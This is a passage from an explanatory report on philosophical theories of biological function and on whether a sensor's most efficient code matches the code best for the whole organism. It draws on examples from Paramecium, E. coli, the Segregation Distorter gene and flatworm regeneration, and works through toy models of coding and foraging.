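- the more they differ from it in kind; and
- the more complex the organisation needed to get from one to the other.

The heart's noise meets none of these criteria, because the explanation only adds noises together to get a noise. The membrane of *Paramecium* meets them much better. The membrane can only spike, and a single turn leads nowhere in particular, but together with the rest of the cell, they bring *Paramecium* to food. Cummins admits that the criteria are matters of degree, so some attributions of function will be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

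His tests measure how much an explanation achieves, not whether the capacity it explains is good for the organism, and critics have found examples that exploit this. In the disease myasthenia gravis, the immune system attacks receptors through which nerves make muscles contract. A full explanation of the resulting weakness would be complicated and mention those receptors, so someone who studied the disease could apparently say that a function of the receptors is to cause paralysis. A *Paramecium* whose membrane spiked when the concentration rose would be very good at getting away from food. It would starve, but its membrane would be performing its function perfectly relative to that capacity.

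The philosopher Carl Craver has developed Cummins's account to deal with part of this. In *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* (2001), he ties functions to mechanisms, so stating a part's function means saying where it sits, when it acts and how it fits into the levels of organisation above it. That leaves open which capacity to explain. In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), he defends a "perspectivalist" view, on which claims about function depend partly on the investigator's point of view. Lee and Dewhurst note that standard definitions already point this way, because they always define a mechanism as one for producing some phenomenon, and somebody has to select that phenomenon.

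Although an investigator chooses to explain how the cell reaches food, others who pick the same capacity can check whether spikes are more frequent when the concentration falls and whether they make the cell turn, so functions are not a matter of opinion. *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* (Dewhurst and Isaac, 2020) raises a more specific objection. Craver also thinks that mechanisms really come in levels, with smaller ones inside larger ones. But scientists decide partly by function what counts as a mechanism and what counts as one of its parts. If functions depend on perspective, the paper argues, it is hard to see how the levels could exist independently of perspective. Someone who wants real levels therefore needs a more substantial account of functions.

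In the dispute with Brette, the bigger problem with perspectivalism is that it makes functions depend on an observer again. His main complaint about coding is that experimenters judge neurons by their own standard instead of the animal's. He told Brain Inspired that nobody would find information by looking inside a neuron, because information is always about something else. Nobody would find causal-role functions there either, because they exist only relative to a whole and an explanation of it. He might accept them as descriptions of how a cell works, but they would not give the membrane a standard of its own to meet.

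One remedy is to use the organism's goal to determine which capacity counts, as in the goal-contribution account. The state a cell tends to bring about does not depend on the observer. But the cell with the reversed membrane ends up far from food as reliably as the normal cell ends up near it, so by that test alone its membrane is still working well. To call the membrane defective, we have to compare it with something beyond the cell's present behaviour, such as what the cell needs to survive or what its ancestors' membranes did. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal function when they explain how bodies work, and that Cummins's original definition does not supply it. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, proposes keeping the definition and adding a requirement about the part's history.

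### When a part can be studied alone

Researchers need to know when they can study a part separately from the whole, whatever gives the part its function. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave a useful answer in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their overall state in the long run.

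Simon's illustration was heat in a building. Take two equal rooms, and suppose that unevenness within a room dies away at a rate $a$, while heat leaks through the wall between them at a much slower rate $\varepsilon$. If the average temperatures of the rooms are $T_1$ and $T_2$, then

$$\frac{dT_1}{dt}=-\varepsilon(T_1-T_2),\qquad \frac{dT_2}{dt}=\varepsilon(T_1-T_2),$$

so the difference between the rooms shrinks as $e^{-2\varepsilon t}$, and unevenness within each room as $e^{-at}$. With $a=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$ per minute, after five minutes less than 1 per cent of the unevenness within a room is left, but the difference between the rooms has shrunk by only about 5 per cent. Someone who wants to know how a room evens out can ignore the room next door. Someone who wants to know its temperature tomorrow can't, but needs only one number from next door, the average.

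Brette's gears are at the opposite extreme. They are rigid, so the movement of one immediately fixes the movement of its neighbours, and no gear can move independently, even briefly. The parking lot can be either kind of system. With ten employees or fewer, each one parks regardless of what the others do, and we can learn all there is to know by experimenting on a single driver. With twelve, the drivers affect one another through the spaces they take. How independent a system's parts are can therefore depend on the conditions under which it operates, and a result found with few drivers may not hold with more.

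The parts of *E. coli*'s sensory system can be studied separately quite well. Attractant changes the activity of CheA at once, while methylation takes seconds to adjust, so a biologist who measures the immediate response can treat methylation as fixed. The cell's own movement also takes time to have much effect, at least in a shallow gradient, where a one-second run of about twenty micrometres hardly changes the concentration. Experiments on cells stuck to glass can therefore reveal much about cells that swim. The visual cortex of mammals is harder to study this way. Brette cites evidence that neurons there respond differently depending on the animal's task. If the task stays the same throughout an experiment, researchers can still measure how a neuron responds during that task, but they should not expect the result to hold for another.

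Under Simon's condition, a researcher can find out what a part does by studying it alone, but judging how well the part works requires knowing its role in the whole. Suppose a *Paramecium*'s cilia had no effect on its membrane. A researcher could then keep the membrane in a dish and measure exactly when it spikes, but could not call its code good or bad without knowing whether spikes trigger turns or prevent them.

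## The case that parts have functions or goals of their own

If a *Paramecium*'s membrane spiked when the food concentration rose, the membrane might count as faulty because of its history, but not because of anything in the cell's present behaviour. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping blood is the function of hearts, for example, because hearts are there because they pump blood and the pumping results from their being there.

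This account is too broad. Suppose a gas pipe leaks and the gas knocks out anyone who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and gas comes out because the leak is there, but we wouldn't say that letting out gas is the leak's function. It is also odd to explain a heart by its own pumping, since it had to exist before it could pump. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) dealt with both problems by appealing to natural selection. On their view, hearts exist today because the pumping of earlier hearts helped their owners survive and have offspring with hearts. A part's function is the effect for which selection kept earlier parts of its kind. The leak has no function because it does not descend from earlier leaks that selection kept.

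Unlike causal roles, these selected-effect functions explain why a part exists. They also exclude effects that are useful only by accident. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) gives the example of a nose, which helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping its owner breathe is its function. Because a function depends on history, a part can have a function it cannot perform. If selection kept the membranes of *Paramecium*'s ancestors because they triggered turns when food became scarcer, then a mutant's reversed membrane has that function too, but fails to perform it. This account doesn't require anyone to choose which capacity to explain, or anything inside the cell to detect the error.

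This gives the membrane a standard of its own, but that standard does not favour the efficient code. A membrane's design is copied only when the whole cell divides, so selection favoured membranes that helped cells to feed, however many bits they carried. The result need not be the best code for the cell today, because selection acted only on the variants that arose, and in the waters where past cells lived. It should still be closer to the goal-directed code than to an efficient code that leaves the cell less well fed.

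The account leaves some doubt about how to state the membrane's function. Spikes made ancestral cells turn, turning kept them near bacteria, and the bacteria fed them. Selection kept the membrane because of this whole chain of effects. Suppose the drop of weak acid in which Jennings's cells gathered held no food. Their membranes would still have triggered turns at the usual moments, but the turns would not have kept the cells near food. Whether the membranes performed their function depends on whether that function is to trigger turns or to keep the cells near food.

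### Genes that spread by spoiling rival sperm

A membrane can multiply only if its cell does well, but some genes can multiply even when they don't help the animal that carries them. An animal carries most of its chromosomes in pairs, and normally half of its sperm or eggs get one member of a pair and half get the other. American Scientist's *Tracking Down a Cheating Gene* recounts how geneticists found an exception in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They bred flies with one chromosome from the wild, which carried genes for red eyes, and a partner chromosome with mutations for white eyes. The flies passed on the wild chromosome but seemed hardly ever to pass on its partner. Geneticists named such chromosomes Segregation Distorter, or SD. Roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the flies in nearly every wild population carry them.

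SD belongs to a class of genes called meiotic drive elements. Most of them gain their advantage by excluding, impairing or killing the sperm or eggs that carry the rival chromosome (Presgraves 2009, *Drive and sperm*), and SD does this to sperm.

A short calculation shows how much harm such a gene can do and still spread. Suppose that carriers have a fraction $s$ fewer offspring than other flies, and that a male carrier passes SD to a share $m$ of his offspring. A female passes it to half of hers, as usual, because SD spoils only sperm. While SD is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy, and in a population of constant size each generation multiplies the number of carriers by

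$$(1-s)\left(m+\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If males passed on both chromosomes equally often, $m$ would be one half, the factor would be $1-s$, and any harmful gene would become rarer. If males pass SD to all their offspring, the factor is $1.5(1-s)$, which is greater than 1 when $s$ is below a third, so SD could spread even if it reduced every carrier's offspring by nearly a third.

*Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter* compares three variants of SD and reports that all of them reduce their carriers' fitness, though not equally. In some crosses, parents with SD also had less fit offspring, whether or not the offspring inherited it. According to a model in the same paper, these fitness losses help explain why distorters are rarer in nature than theory had predicted.

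On the selected-effect account, SD has the function of spoiling rival sperm, because earlier copies spread by doing so, even though this harms the fly. The goal-contribution account has to deny that SD has a function, because spoiling sperm contributes to no goal of the fly. SD sits in the fly's own chromosomes, and the fly's cells copy it along with everything else. So although someone who thinks that function belongs to the organism might call SD a parasite rather than a part, it seems more natural to say that a part can have a function that conflicts with what the whole needs.

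Such conflicts require a part to have some way of being copied that doesn't depend on the success of the whole. SD has one because it acts while the fly is making sperm. The enzyme CheA in *E. coli* and the membrane of *Paramecium* have no obvious way of doing this. Selection gives parts like these a function, but there is little reason to expect that function to differ from helping the cell.

### Selection within a lifetime

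Garson argues that natural selection is not the only process that creates functions. An animal that gets food by pressing a lever presses it more often, so it acquires the behaviour because of the behaviour's effect. The immune system similarly multiplies antibodies that fit an invader. Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another or to muscles. Synapses do not reproduce, so under older versions of the theory they had no selected functions of their own. He therefore widens the definition of a part's function to whatever activity caused the part to be reproduced *or retained* in preference to others in a population.

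Experiments on kittens by Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel in the 1960s illustrate this. If a kitten had one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they did not recover when the cover came off. Disuse alone does not explain the loss, because kittens with both eyes covered kept neurons that responded to both. The connections from the open eye must have driven out those from the covered one. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquired a new function, to carry visual information to the rest of the brain, because that is why the brain retained them.

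A synapse's function depends on what it has to do to win. If the more active synapse wins, its function might strictly be only to be active, though active synapses usually carry useful signals too. While the eye is covered, the takeover helps the kitten by sharpening vision in the working eye. Once the cover is off, the same synapses keep doing what won them their places, but the kitten has lost much of the use of the eye that was covered. So the standard that a selection process inside the animal sets for a part can stop matching the animal's needs.

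A wider definition risks giving functions to almost anything that lasts. Hard rocks on a beach survive the waves longer than soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population, because the survival of one makes no difference to the others. For rocks that lie in a pile and grind each other down, he uses a measure called linkage, the share of all possible pairs whose members affect each other's survival. Ten rocks in a pyramid have 45 possible pairs, of which only 18 touch, so their linkage is 0.4. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one does. Each of the competing synapses affects all the others' chances of survival, so their linkage is close to 1.

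To apply this to a component of a trained network, one would have to find the components it competed with. Gradient training adjusts every connection in the direction that improves a score, so it changes components without selecting among them. In this respect it resembles Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Garson holds that Hebb's rule alone creates no new functions, because it doesn't select anything.

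Pruning might meet Garson's conditions. Suppose engineers train a network with 1,000 units, measure how much its score drops when each one is removed, and keep the 100 whose removal lowers it most. Each unit kept is there because of what it does, and it takes a place from another. If the engineers instead kept every unit whose removal lowered the score by more than a fixed amount, no unit would take another's place, and the survivors would be more like the rocks on the beach, even if they were the same 100 units. It is odd that a quota would create functions and a threshold would not, which may be a reason to doubt the condition that one part must take another's place. Garson, however, offers his theory only for living things.

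Millikan has a different account of how new structures get functions, which doesn't require them to have had rivals. If selection favoured a brain that adapts its wiring to its surroundings, then a new piece of wiring can derive a function from the process that made it. A component might derive a function from its training in the same way, but that function would then come from whatever gave the training its purpose.

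### Parts that maintain what maintains them

Both versions of the selected-effect account treat a claim about what a heart is for as a claim about the past. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that biologists usually also mean something about the body they are studying. They look for the source of function in how a living system maintains itself.

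Their simplest example of self-maintenance is a candle flame. The flame vaporises wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and the burning produces the flame. They call a circle of dependence like this closure. It explains why the flame is there by what it does, without any ancestors, and it sets a kind of norm, since a flame that stopped drawing in oxygen would go out. They do not think that the parts of a flame have functions, though, because all its molecules merely add up to one structure that does one thing. A part has a function, in their view, if

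1. it helps to maintain the organisation of the system;
2. that organisation produces and maintains the part; and
3. the system produces various distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

The heart's pumping counts as a function because it helps keep the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. Oxygen also helps keep the body alive, but the body does not make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional. The heart's noise does not ordinarily help maintain the body, but they allow it a secondary function where doctors use it to diagnose illness, because medical care then helps keep the patient, and so the heart, alive.

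*Paramecium*'s membrane meets the same conditions. It makes the cell turn when food becomes scarcer, which helps the cell feed and so renew its membrane. Anyone who thinks, like Brette, that living systems have intrinsic goals because they must maintain their own organisation should welcome this view. The parts help maintain the cell and are maintained by it, so the process that gives the cell its goal seems to give them functions too. Bickhard, whose criticism of coding resembles Brette's, drew this conclusion. Mossio and colleagues describe the account of function he developed with Wayne Christensen as fundamentally the same as theirs.

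A reversed membrane would be dysfunctional on this account because the cell still produces it but it no longer helps to maintain the cell. To say that it *should* help, however, we have to treat the cell as one of a class of cells whose membranes do. If we class it as a *Paramecium* because of its ancestry, the account depends partly on history after all.

Reproduction is a harder problem, because sperm do nothing to keep a male alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function with respect to the individual, and suggest that they have one in a larger system that continues through the generations. Individuals keep this system going, and it produces new individuals. They admitted in 2009 that they had yet to work out a theory of such systems, and returned to the matter in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011).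 The proposal gives sperm a function, but it also narrows the gap between the two accounts, because a lineage that keeps producing a part because of what earlier parts of that kind did looks much like a history of selection.

Other parts seem to work against survival. Many animal cells can make proteins that kill the cell, though these may help to maintain the body by getting rid of damaged cells. A worker bee often dies after stinging, but the sting protects the hive. In each case we find a function if we look at a larger whole, so a claim about function is incomplete until we say which whole we mean. SD does not seem to fit this pattern, since it harms the flies that carry it and does not benefit the population. It has a function on the selected-effect account but apparently none on the organisational account. Which answer is better depends on whether we want functions to explain why parts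 exist or how living things maintain themselves.

### Cells with goals

A part can have a function without having a goal. In a 2020 essay, the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the stronger claim that biologists should treat cells and tissues as agents with goals. They did not mean that cells consciously plan. Dennett had long held that we are justified in describing something as having goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. On this view, something without a brain can have goals, and an agent with goals can consist of simpler agents with simpler goals.

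The flatworm experiments described in Chis-Ciure and Levin's *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* show the appeal of attributing goals to parts. If someone cuts off both ends of a planarian flatworm, the middle piece grows a new head and a new tail. Experimenters used a drug to change the pattern of voltages across a worm's tissue. The worm still looked normal and had one head, but when they cut it, the middle piece grew two heads, and it did so again after later cuts. Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret the voltage pattern as a stored goal, the body that the cells will build if the worm is injured. An experimenter who knows the pattern can predict the result without knowing how each cell contributes.

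They quote William James's description of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it, and propose a way to measure it. Let $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ be the average cost, in time or energy, of reaching a goal by a random walk, and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ the average cost for the organism. The search efficiency is

$$K=\log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}.$$

A $K$ of 0 means that the organism does no better than chance, and each further unit means that it is ten times more efficient. For the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical attractant, they use a distance $L$ of 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths. An amoeba that wanders at random spreads out at a rate $D$ of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so they estimate that a blind search takes $L^2/D$, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that the directed journey takes 100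 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times more efficient than chance, which gives a $K$ between 2.18 and 2.30.

Chis-Ciure and Levin say plainly that $K$ is only as good as the random walk in the comparison. They show that another common formula, $L^2/2D$, would halve the time for the blind search and lower $K$ by 0.3, and they take the small size of the change as a sign of robustness. But other reasonable choices matter far more. The formula $L^2/2D$ describes a walk along a line with a wall at the starting point. If the wall is instead a distance $R$ behind the start, the walker can waste time in the wrong direction, and the average time becomes

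$$\tau_{\text{blind}}=\frac{L^2+2LR}{2D}.$$

| Random walk used for comparison | Average time for the blind search | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wall at the starting point | 7,500–10,000 seconds | 1.88–2.00 |
| Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula, $L^2/D$ | 15,000–20,000 seconds | 2.18–2.30 |
| Wall one millimetre behind the start | 157,500–210,000 seconds | 3.20–3.32 |
| No wall | infinite | infinite |

The amoeba behaves in the same way in every row. In a big enough dish, $K$ can be as high as one likes.

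The amoeba's travel time, the other half of the ratio, is also uncertain. Chis-Ciure and Levin have it covering 100 micrometres in 100 seconds, but elsewhere in the paper they say that it puts out a protrusion about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. If each protrusion carried the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take about 500 seconds. With their own random walk, $K$ would then be about 1.5 to 1.6, which would still make the amoeba 30 to 40 times more efficient than chance.

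An amoeba is a whole organism, but Chis-Ciure and Levin's second example is closer to the question about parts because it concerns the cells of a flatworm. Barium destroys the worm's head, and over 37 days the worm grows a new one that tolerates barium. About 2,700 genes change their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that success requires the right combination of ten of these genes and that a blind search would try combinations at random, which gives a $K$ of about 21. If five genes were enough, the same calculation would give about 8.6, so much of the result comes from an assumption about how hard the problem is.

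A more basic limitation is that we have to specify the goal before we can calculate $K$. A *Paramecium* with a reversed membrane would score very well if we named "far from food" as its goal. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom much faster than it would by random steps, so it also scores well unless the random walk already accounts for gravity. A high $K$ shows that something reaches a state efficiently, but not that the state is a goal, let alone a part's own goal.

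Chis-Ciure and Levin would probably accept this, because they regard claims about a system's goals as relative to an observer and want to judge them by the discoveries they lead to. That is a sensible way to choose research methods, but it does not give parts goals in the sense that interests Brette, who wants a standard that comes from the living system rather than the person studying it.

### A neuron that controls its own input

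Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024) make a more specific proposal in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*. They model a neuron as a controller, which uses its output to bring its surroundings to a desired state. The surroundings include other neurons, the body and the outside world, and the neuron learns about them only through its input. In *What does a neuron do?*, a talk on the same model, Chklovskii contrasts it with the view of a neuron as an efficient encoder. He thinks that view has trouble explaining what motor neurons do.

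In the simplest version, a single number $x_t$ describes the surroundings at time $t$, and the neuron responds with an output $u_t$. The next state is

$$x_{t+1}=a x_t+b u_t,$$

where $a$ says how the surroundings change by themselves and $b$ how the neuron's output affects them. The target is $x=0$. If the neuron responds in proportion to its input, so that $u_t=w x_t$, then the next state is $(a+bw)x_t$, and the neuron reaches the target in one step if $w=-a/b$. With $a=1.2$ and $b=0.5$, for example, the surroundings would drift further and further from zero if left alone, and a response of $w=-2.4$ brings them back at once.

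In the model, the neuron is not given $a$ or $b$ and computes $w$ directly from its past inputs and outputs. This requires some randomness. If the neuron always responded with the same $w$, those inputs and outputs would reveal only the sum $a+bw$, not how much of a change the neuron itself caused. In simulations, Moore and colleagues changed $a$ and $b$ partway through and later gave $x$ a push. Controllers with a fixed response failed to adapt and often became unstable, but they recovered when the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the output.

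The model also accounts for how the timing of spikes affects learning. A synapse often strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. The weakening is puzzling because the later spike cannot have helped cause the earlier one. But if the receiving neuron is a controller, the later spike carries feedback about the effect of that neuron's output. Moore and colleagues add that a controller's need for noise might explain why neurons respond to a constant current with irregular spikes, which efficient coding does not predict. These explanations make the model worth taking seriously, but they cover effects that neuroscientists already knew about. The model also assumes its target of zero, which no one has measured in a neuron.

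If we say that a part has such a target, we predict that it will find another way to reach the same state when the rest of the system changes. A part that only contributes to the goal of the whole, as the heart does by pumping, need not do this. For example, a membrane that always spikes when food becomes scarcer serves a *Paramecium* well if spikes trigger turns, but badly if spikes hold them off. In the model, changing from one kind of cell to the other changes the sign of $b$. A membrane that learned as the model neuron does would discover this change and reverse its code.

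The receptor cluster of *E. coli* passes a weak version of this test, since adaptation restores CheA's usual activity. We could call that level of activity the cluster's goal, but biologists already understand the feedback loop, so the word "goal" adds nothing to their explanation. The word is more useful for the flatworm, where biologists can identify the state that the cells bring about but not every step in the process.

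Having its own target can also lead a part away from what the whole needs. Suppose the membrane's target were to keep the food concentration around the cell from falling. Turns would help, but so would paralysed cilia, because a cell that stays put in still water with a steady concentration of food meets no falls. If most of the food lay elsewhere, the membrane would reach its target and the cell would starve. To find out whether a real neuron has a target, experimenters could reverse the effect of its spikes on its own input and see whether it reverses its response. They would then have to observe the whole animal to learn whether the neuron's target benefits the animal.

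## Whether the best code for a sensor differs from the best code for the swimmer

Brette's argument depends on the efficient code and the goal-directed code being different in general, and a small model is enough to check whether they are. The model below was invented for this report as an illustration and is much simpler than any real cell.

At each step, the swimmer meets a change in concentration $s$, which is equally likely to take any value between −1, a steep fall, and 1, a steep rise. The sensor sends one bit, spike or no spike, without noise. If there is no spike, the swimmer keeps going and gains $s$, which is a loss when $s$ is negative. If there is a spike, the swimmer turns and loses a fixed amount $c$, because turning takes time and energy. Either way, the next $s$ is random.

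An efficient one-bit sensor has to spike in half of all steps. The median of $s$ is 0, so the sensor spikes when $s$ is below 0, and it carries 1 bit. In *Normative approaches to neural coding and behavior*, Hermundstad applies the same rule to a light-sensing neuron, which could fire whenever the light is brighter than the median.

To find the goal-directed code, suppose the sensor spikes whenever $s$ is below some threshold $\theta$. The cell's average gain per step is then

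$$G(\theta)=\frac12\int_\theta^1 s\,ds-\frac{c(1+\theta)}{2}=\frac{1-\theta^2}{4}-\frac{c(1+\theta)}{2}.$$

The slope of this function is $-(\theta+c)/2$, so the gain is greatest at $\theta=-c$. The cell should therefore not turn in response to a fall that harms it less than turning would.

With $c=0.5$, the goal-directed code spikes only when $s$ is below −0.5, which happens in a quarter of steps. It carries 0.81 bits and gains the cell an average of 0.0625 per step. The efficient code carries 1 bit but gains the cell 0, the same as never turning. No other 1-bit code does better, including one that spikes on steep changes in either direction. Any 1-bit code makes the cell turn in half of all steps. Averaged over all steps, the cell loses 0.25 by turning and gains at most 0.25 from the steps when it doesn't turn.

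The cell does worse with the efficient code because that code separates the wrong inputs. It distinguishes slight falls from slight rises, though the cell should swim on in both cases, and it groups slight falls with steep ones, which call for a turn. The goal-directed code carries 0.81 bits of information about whether a turn would bring a net benefit, compared with 0.31 bits for the efficient code.

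| Cost of a turn, $c$ | Best threshold | Information in the goal-directed code | Gain with the goal-directed code | Gain with the efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.99 bits | 0.2025 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.95 bits | 0.1406 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.81 bits | 0.0625 | 0 |

For $c$ up to 0.5, the cell loses $c^2/4$ a step by having the efficient sensor. (Above 0.5, it would do better to ignore that sensor's spikes.) The two codes coincide only if turns carry no penalty, so in this model they normally differ. But the loss can be very small. At $c=0.1$, it is about 1 per cent of what the cell could have gained, and at $c=0.25$ about 11 per cent.

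If the goal is reversed, so that the cell flees the substance and gains $-s$ by swimming on, the goal-directed code with $c=0.5$ spikes when $s$ is above 0.5. The efficient code stays the same because the water and the sensor haven't changed. If the fleeing cell kept a sensor that spikes below 0, it would turn whenever it was getting away and lose 0.5 a step. A sensor that spikes *above* 0 is just as efficient, but it would only raise the cell's net gain to 0. The efficient boundary is at 0 whichever side the spikes are on, while the two goals need boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5. Since only the goal has changed, no standard based on the sensor's inputs and limits alone could pick the best code for both cells.

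### Sensors with many signal levels

If the whole only has to choose between two actions, the problem nearly disappears when the sensor can send a few more levels than one bit allows. With four levels, an efficient sensor would place its boundaries at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and a cell with $c=0.5$ could do as well as possible by turning only at the lowest level. In general, the cell loses $d^2/4$ per step if it uses a boundary that is a distance $d$ from the best place. An efficient sensor with $N$ levels always has a boundary within $1/N$ of the best place, so the loss is at most $1/(4N^2)$.

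If the right action varies continuously with $s$, as when a muscle has to pull just hard enough, every input needs a slightly different response. Each level stands for a range of inputs, so some error is unavoidable. The remaining choice is where to put the levels close together.

Let $p(s)$ be the probability density of the inputs and $\lambda(s)$ the density of levels, that is, the share of the $N$ levels per unit of $s$. Misra, Goyal and Varshney (2008), in *Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing*, give approximations that become exact as $N$ grows. The entropy of the signal is

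$$H\approx h+\log_2 N+\int p(s)\log_2\lambda(s)\,ds,$$

where $h$ depends only on the inputs. This is greatest when $\lambda(s)=p(s)$, so that the sensor uses all its levels equally often.

Now let $w(s)$ be what an error at $s$ costs the whole, per unit of squared error. A level near $s$ covers a range of width $1/(N\lambda(s))$, and the average squared error within a range is one twelfth of its width squared. The average cost is therefore

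$$\frac{1}{12N^2}\int\frac{p(s)\,w(s)}{\lambda(s)^2}\,ds,\qquad\text{which is smallest when}\qquad \lambda(s)\propto\bigl(p(s)\,w(s)\bigr)^{1/3}.$$

These rules can give very different sensors. Suppose that $s$ is below 0 eight times out of nine, that it is equally likely to be anywhere within each half of its range, and that the sensor has nine levels. An efficient sensor gives eight levels to the common half and one to the rare half, and carries 3.17 bits. If errors of the same size are equally harmful everywhere, the cube-root rule gives six levels to the common half and three to the rare half. This sensor carries only 2.98 bits, but its average squared error is less than a third of the efficient sensor's. If errors in the rare half are 64 times as harmful, perhaps because rare inputs mean danger, the best division is three levels for the common half and six for the rare half. The efficient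 sensor would still divide its levels eight and one, and its errors would do the swimmer 24 times as much harm as those of the best division.

So the two rules disagree even when $w$ is constant. This disagreement arises when engineers store a neural network's weights with fewer bits. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) contrasts the cube-root rule with quantile quantisation, which uses every stored value equally often. For weights that follow a bell curve, the cube root of the density is a bell curve about 1.7 times as wide, so the cube-root rule puts more levels on rare, large weights than quantile quantisation does.

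Misra and colleagues give an example in which the difference comes entirely from $w$. A sensor measures a quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the receiver needs to know its square. The square changes faster when the quantity is large, so errors matter more there. Evenly spaced levels carry the most information, but they make the average squared error in the result 54 per cent larger than it is with the best spacing.

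If the limit is on the signal's entropy rather than the number of levels, the best density of levels is proportional to $\sqrt{w(s)}$, so it depends on how much errors matter at each $s$. The frequency of each input, $p(s)$, has no effect on it. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) mentions the well-known case in which what matters is the size of an error relative to the stimulus, and the best levels then lie on a logarithmic scale whatever the statistics of the inputs.

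Two further models apply similar reasoning to neurons. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) judges tuning curves, which describe how a neuron's average response depends on a stimulus, by the motor responses that later stages could build from them. The motor responses needed determined whether the best set contained more curves that rise steadily or more that peak in the middle. Hermundstad compares two aims for a neuron in an environment that occasionally switches between two states. The neuron should be most sensitive to the stimuli common in the current state if it is to report each stimulus accurately, but to detect a switch it should shift its sensitivity towards stimuli that would reveal one, which makes its reports of current stimuli less accurate.

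### When the code changes the inputs

All these calculations take $p(s)$ as given, although a swimming cell affects its own inputs. The one-bit model left this out by giving the cell a random $s$ at every step, whatever it had just done.

A small change puts the loop back. A turn still leads to a random $s$, but if the cell swims on, its $s$ now stays the same with probability three quarters and is otherwise random again. Good headings therefore last. For a threshold $\theta$ and $c=0.5$, the share of steps with a spike and the average gain are

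$$\frac{1+\theta}{5-3\theta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(\theta)=\frac{(1+\theta)(3-4\theta)}{10-6\theta}.$$

With a threshold of 0, the sensor spikes in only 20 per cent of steps, because the cell keeps a rising heading and drops a falling one. The spikes then carry 0.72 bits. Suppose the sensor moves its threshold to the new median of its inputs, 0.375, so as to spike in half of steps and carry more information. The cell now drops some good headings too, which changes the mix of inputs, and the sensor spikes in only 35 per cent of steps. It has to move its threshold again, and the process settles only when the threshold reaches 0.6.

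| Threshold | Steps with a spike | Information per step | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (best without the loop) | 8% | 0.39 bits | 0.19 |
| 0 | 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.30 |
| 0.10 (best with the loop) | 24% | 0.79 bits | 0.304 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.15 |

By the time the sensor carries a full bit, the cell turns away from four in five of the headings it tries, and earns about half as much as it did with a threshold of 0. (The table counts information one step at a time. Successive inputs are now related, so the rate over a long period would be lower.)

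The loop also moves the goal-directed threshold, from −0.5 to 0.10. A turn is worth more than its effect over a single step, because it may give the cell a good heading that lasts. Someone who measured the water, the sensor and the immediate penalty for a turn, but did not know how long headings last, would get both codes wrong. So even the efficient code, which was supposed to belong to the sensor alone, depends here on how the rest of the cell responds to spikes.

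### A forager that maximises information

Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas (2018) asked a related question about a whole animal. Some researchers had suggested that the behaviour that is best for survival must also make the best use of information. *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* gives a counterexample.

A creature and a food source live on a ring of sites. At each step, the source moves one site clockwise with probability $x$, one site anticlockwise with probability $x$, and otherwise stays where it is. The creature can jump to any site. When it lands, it learns exactly how far away the source is, but not in which direction. It knows $x$ and remembers everything it has learned.

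Suppose the creature has just found out that the source is at site 10. As long as $x$ is below one third, site 10 is where the source is most likely to be next. But if the creature goes there and finds that the source is one site away, it cannot tell whether the source is at 9 or 11. From site 11, a distance of 0, 1 or 2 would mean that the source was at 11, 10 or 9. The creature therefore learns the most by going to site 9 or 11, even though it can expect the most food right away at site 10.

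Agarwala and colleagues compared three strategies. Under *Infomax*, the creature always reduces its uncertainty as much as possible. Under *Max-Likelihood*, it always goes to the most likely site. Under *Hybrid*, it goes to the most likely site when it knows where the source was, and otherwise looks for information. The creature's average intake depends on how food thins out around the source. In the simplest case, a predator eats only if it lands on exactly the right site, and their formulas give the following shares of steps on which it eats.

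| Chance $x$ of a move each way | Infomax | Hybrid | Max-Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 37.5% | 35.3% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 30.6% | 32.6% |
| 0.333 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 30.8% |

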